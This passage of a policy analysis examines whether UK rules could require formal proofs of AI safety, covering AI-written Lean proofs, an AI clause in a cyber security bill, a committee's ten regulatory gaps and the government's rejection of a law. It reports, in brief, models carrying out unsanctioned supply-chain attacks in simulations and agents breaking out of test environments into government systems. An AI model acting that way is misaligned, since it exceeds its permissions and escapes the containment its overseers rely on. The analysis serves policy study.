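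The main reason to want a sound bound is that it would cover attacks nobody has invented yet. But this advice gave ministers good grounds not to require one from frontier developers in 2026, since no developer could have supplied it. Ministers could have decided against a rule for that reason alone and still thought the research worthwhile. The advice does not explain why they announced neither a plan to use guarantees once the methods were ready nor a narrower rule for software that engineers can already verify.

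### Whether AI-written proofs have changed the outlook

Some researchers think formal verification is no longer too laborious for most purposes, contrary to the usual view. ARIA's cybersecurity projects are based on the same idea. Kim Morrison, who works on the programming language and proof checker Lean, gave a practical demonstration in early 2026. Morrison used Anthropic's Claude to rewrite zlib, a widely used data compression library, in Lean and to prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. Lean checked the proof, so nobody had to trust Claude to have got it right.

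Proving the specification and code of SHOLIS, the 1990s helicopter landing system, took 6.5% of the project's effort. Even if such tools had eliminated that work, they would have saved little on a program of that size. They would have helped suppliers without experienced proof engineers more. A government that wanted to require proof for critical software today could therefore expect more companies to be able to comply.

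Morrison's theorem also shows how much still depends on the specification. A program that compressed nothing and left every file unchanged would also satisfy the theorem. That gap is easy to see, and a compression library has tests for how small its files are, but a gap in a specification for a chatbot's behaviour could be much harder to notice.

Another obstacle for frontier models is that the statement people want to prove may be false, which better provers cannot change. In September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations, more often than the company's earlier models did. It is therefore impossible to prove that such a model never takes unsanctioned action. Developers would first have to build a model that never does this, or put the model inside a system that blocks the action. The theory side of the Alignment Project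 may help with the first, and ARIA's work on containing AI agents with the second.

AI could also help write specifications, as Dalrymple planned from the start, but people would still have to check that a draft means what they want. A security engineer can read a one-page rule about network connections and dispute any line of it. A full specification of harmless conversation might run to thousands of pages of mathematics, mostly written by an AI, and an official who accepted it without understanding it would be trusting that AI.

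## New powers over AI companies and the dispute over safety evidence before release

On 12 October 2026, the day AISI said it had no wish to mandate requirements, the AI minister told Parliament that the government could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks of advanced AI. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement, promised to consider how a bill then before the House of Lords could better protect essential services. A week later the government tabled a new clause that would give it powers over AI companies. In November a committee of MPs called for safety evidence before release, and in December a cabinet minister rejected a law requiring independent tests.

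### An AI clause in a cyber security bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the security rules for essential services, such as energy, and for the technology firms they depend on. Much of it concerns the response to incidents. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), an organisation would have 24 hours to notify the authorities of a serious incident and 72 hours to send a fuller report, even if the incident had not yet disrupted a service. These reports could show officials how AI systems fail, but only once the systems were in use.

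In August it was unclear whether the bill covered chatbots. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes an amendment by Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, that would add "an AI product or service" to the definition of a digital service. It was a probing amendment, which peers use to make a minister explain what a bill means.

The government tabled its own clause on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the purpose was to learn how AI security incidents occur and stop them happening again. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow.

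Smith (2026), a critic of the clause, writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their platforms and require developers to test their own models. Ministers could impose sanctions on those that refused. On Smith's reading, a developer anywhere in the world could come under the bill as a "critical supplier" if an energy company used its model or built a product on its openly downloadable weights. For example, an American developer might become a critical supplier to the British electricity system if the firm running the grid's batteries used its language model to plan maintenance.

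Smith's main complaint was that the government had added the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, leaving peers and MPs little time to examine it. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' amendments on 7 December, so the bill was not yet law when Reynolds gave his interview.

### Whether the clause could carry a requirement for proof

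A power to require tests might not cover proofs. Regulations can't go beyond the power Parliament grants in an Act, so a developer ordered to supply a proof under a power to require "testing" could challenge the order in court. A power to require "evidence of security" would be wider. Inspectors might be able to ask for proofs that a company already had, but that would not oblige any company to create one.

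Companies could still use proof voluntarily. The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which the bill amends, already require operators of essential services to take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures. A formally verified firewall, like the one Dalrymple proposed for ARIA's first cybersecurity demonstration, could be one such measure, but so could an ordinary firewall that had passed its tests.

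As Smith and Telecompaper describe it, the clause provides much of what the fourth level of the scale calls for: a power over companies, and a consultation followed by regulations. But neither reports any plan to make companies provide guarantees or to let them use proof to comply. In a statement, Narayan promises stronger cyber defences and a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents, neither of which depends on proof.

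An earlier proposal came closer. MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to ‘hostile states’ face UK block* (2026) reported that amendments listed in August would have required regulated AI services to "prove" that they cannot conduct or support attacks on critical infrastructure. MLex described the list as government plans, but Parliament's running lists for the bill mix ministers' amendments with those of other peers, so the proposal is weak evidence of what ministers wanted.

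In a law, "prove" usually means satisfying a regulator or a court, and the drafter probably meant nothing more mathematical. But read literally, the requirement covers everything a service can do, which no finite set of tests can establish. A regulator that enforced it strictly would have to ask for something like a formal guarantee.

The two halves of the requirement would need very different kinds of verification. To show that an AI agent can't *conduct* an attack on a power station, engineers could try to prove that it has no network route to the station's controls. Whether a model's answer *supports* an attack depends on who is asking. Smith notes that someone had just used OpenAI's tools to discover a vulnerability in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. A defender and an attacker could ask the same question about a piece of code and receive the same answer.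 A model that provably never helped the attacker would therefore have to refuse the defender too, unless the system around it could reliably tell them apart.

### The committee's ten gaps

The renamed Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which questioned Narayan in July about AISI's lack of legal powers, opened a longer inquiry on 13 October. It heard first from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, then from representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, who responded to them, and then from AISI and government officials. In *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee said it would assess the protections proposed in the cyber bill against this evidence.

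Its first report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, came out on 18 November 2026. Citing OECD estimates, the committee said AI could add up to £38 billion to output each year. But it argued that people and businesses won't adopt AI they don't trust, and that recent incidents, in which agents broke out of test environments and accessed government systems, had damaged that trust. Clifford had treated slow regulators as an obstacle to adoption in his January 2025 plan, and the committee thought missing rules were an obstacle too.

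The committee praised AISI but identified three things that voluntary cooperation can't guarantee: access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, and action when AISI's safety assessment differs from the company's. The third matters most in a dispute about evidence, because a developer that disagrees with AISI can release its model anyway.

The report lists ten gaps in Britain's framework. A proof could help with at least five of them.

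| Gap | What the committee found missing | What a proof could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| I | Definitions of acceptable harm, and risk thresholds | A bound to compare with the threshold, once there is one |
| III | Independent verification of safety claims | A certificate that an outsider can check |
| IV | Controls on training, internal use and containment | Assurance that a test environment blocks forbidden connections |
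| V | Safety evidence before release | Evidence that doesn't depend on first exposing the public |
| VIII | Safeguards for irreversible release | Assurance about a model that its developer can't recall |

The other five are powers of access, incident reporting, the power to halt deployment, liability, and protection for whistleblowers.

On thresholds, the committee wanted the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. That would fill a hole that the Department for Transport chose to leave open for self-driving cars. It would also be harder than picking one number. Suppose the limit were a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that any one model contributes to a major attack on the electricity grid, and 40 such models were in use (both figures are invented). The chance that at least one of them does so is no more than the sum of the separate chances:

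P(any attack) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p₄₀ = 40 × 1/10,000 = 1/250.

The inequality holds whether or not the risks are independent. To keep the total at 1 in 10,000, a government would have to divide that allowance among the companies and revise each share whenever a new model arrived. No company could do this on its own, which supports the committee's view of who should decide.

Independent verification matters because a company can choose which results to report. If an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing a test by luck, and its developer can run ten independent versions of the test and publish only a pass, the developer will have a pass to publish about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). An outside tester who sees every run would not be misled. Proof is less vulnerable to this kind of selection, since repeating the search doesn't produce a valid proof of a false statement. But a developer could try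 different world models until one gave the answer it wanted, so an independent reviewer would still have to examine the premises.

### What "safety-proof evidence" means

The report's summary describes the fifth gap as the "absence of safety-proof evidence before release". This is almost certainly not a call for mathematical proof. The contents page calls the chapter on the same gap "Pre-release safety evidence", without the word "proof". The committee also observes that frontier AI, unlike a tool built for one task, can serve many purposes, which is why it is so hard to specify. If MPs had wanted a theorem about such a system, they would have had to explain how a company could supply one, and the summary doesn't.

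A documented safety case is a much more natural reading. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes the usual procedure. A developer prepares the case before a major decision, such as whether to deploy a system. An independent third party, such as an auditor, reviews it, and then a board of directors, a regulator or another decision-maker uses it to decide. Four of the committee's gaps closely match parts of this procedure. Gap V is the lack of a safety case, gap III is the lack of an independent reviewer, gap I is the lack of a definition of "safe enough", and gap VII is the lack of power to refuse approval.

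The summary does not specify what form the evidence must take. According to the summary, AISI is not a regulator, so either someone else would have to judge the case or AISI's role would have to change. Whoever judged the case could accept a proof as part of the evidence. A developer might prove that its testing environment is sealed, and rely on test results and expert judgement for the claim that the model won't help anyone build a weapon. It could also submit a case with no proofs. The proposal therefore reaches the third level of the scale at most, and a select committee can only recommend it.

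### The government's answer

Governments normally reply to a select committee in writing within two months. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, answered the general demand for a law sooner, on BBC One's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg* on 6 December. Faisal (2026), in *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*, quotes him as saying that a legal step that lost Britain access to frontier models "would be counterproductive". Reynolds said no country could deal with the problem by passing a law on its own, because the most advanced models appear first in the United States and later in China. He applied the same argument to compulsory independent testing. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, reports that he said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and making the risks disappear.

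The day before the interview, Blaise Metreweli, head of the intelligence service MI6, gave a speech calling on developers to allow independent testing of their most powerful models before release. A minister could support that appeal without making such testing a legal duty. Instead of a law, Reynolds offered preparedness, work with international partners and a "sovereign capability", meaning a domestic AI industry that would make Britain less dependent on foreign models.

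His position is in tension with the cyber clause. Smith says the clause would let ministers require developers to test their models, and that a developer that disliked this could stop supplying British energy companies. The two positions are compatible if ministers use the clause only for models that essential services rely on, and don't make every developer pass a test before release. But the government would still accept some risk to access to protect those services. The disagreement with the committee is therefore partly about how much risk to accept, and for which uses.

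### Why a strict standard puts access at risk

Ministers use "access" to mean two things. In July Narayan was defending AISI's access to models for testing, which companies grant voluntarily. Reynolds was worried about whether British businesses and public services could use the models. A law could guarantee AISI's access but put British users' access at risk, because a developer could avoid the testing by choosing not to sell in Britain.

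Britain is particularly exposed to this choice because it imports its most capable models. At the Labour conference that autumn, Narayan said Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. Breese quotes a lawyer who thought Narayan was overstating the law, since training on unlicensed material usually leads to a civil claim rather than a prosecution. Still, a British evidence rule would mostly apply to companies that had already built their products for other markets.

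Such a company would compare its profit in Britain with the cost of the evidence. Suppose a model earns £10 billion in profit worldwide, of which 3%, or £300 million, comes from Britain (again, invented figures). The developer would pay £50 million for a set of independent tests to stay in the British market, but not £1 billion for a more demanding form of evidence. If countries that supplied 40% of its profit accepted the same evidence, it would pay the £1 billion to protect £4 billion. A group of countries could therefore impose a strict standard much more easily than Britain could alone.

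The calculation is worse for a compulsory proof. No developer could have obtained a proof of safety for a general-purpose model in 2026, whatever it spent, so the rule would have kept out all such models, including those that were safe enough. Even where proof is possible, verifiers are conservative and reject some acceptable systems. Testing produces fewer of these false rejections but more false approvals. If 18 of 20 new models were acceptable, a good testing regime might admit 17 of them and one of the two unacceptable models. A proof requirement would admit none, so Britain would give up 17 useful models to keep out one dangerous one. Whether that is a good trade depends on how dangerous that model is, but few governments would make it without first trying to improve the tests.

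Keeping a model out of Britain also protects the country less than it seems to, because an attacker abroad could still use it against British hospitals or power companies, whose defenders might then have weaker tools. The committee acknowledged a version of this problem, noting that firms in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law, develop most of the leading models, and that open-weight models are difficult to control once released.

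The government's argument also has weaknesses. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, which has a comprehensive AI law. Britain reached 7% without any law on frontier AI, so such a law might explain the difference of about four percentage points, and other European rules may account for some of that. If the committee's £38 billion were spread evenly over all releases, and Britain lost the whole benefit of each one affected, the extra four points would cost about £1.5 billion a year. The true cost could be much lower, since many releases are only delayed, or higher, if companies withheld their best models.

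Those figures describe the effect of European rules, though, and none of those rules demands a mathematical proof. They suggest that Britain could probably ask for a documented safety case without losing most of its access, particularly as the leading companies promised in Seoul to do much of the same work. We can't infer from them what would happen under a requirement that no company can meet.

The argument from access is also weak for narrower systems. If one supplier of battery controllers refused to provide a proof, a rival might provide one. British firms can also build and verify the software used to contain an AI agent, even when the agent comes from California. Reynolds was talking about frontier models, and the government could ask for proof in these cases without contradicting his reasoning.

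Both sides expect to pursue the matter internationally. Burnham has promised to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to develop a "new global code" for AI. The committee is collecting evidence on a global convention to be agreed the same year. It also wants domestic law, partly because negotiations may fail. Reynolds thinks that if Britain passed a law first, it would lose access to the models without making them safer.
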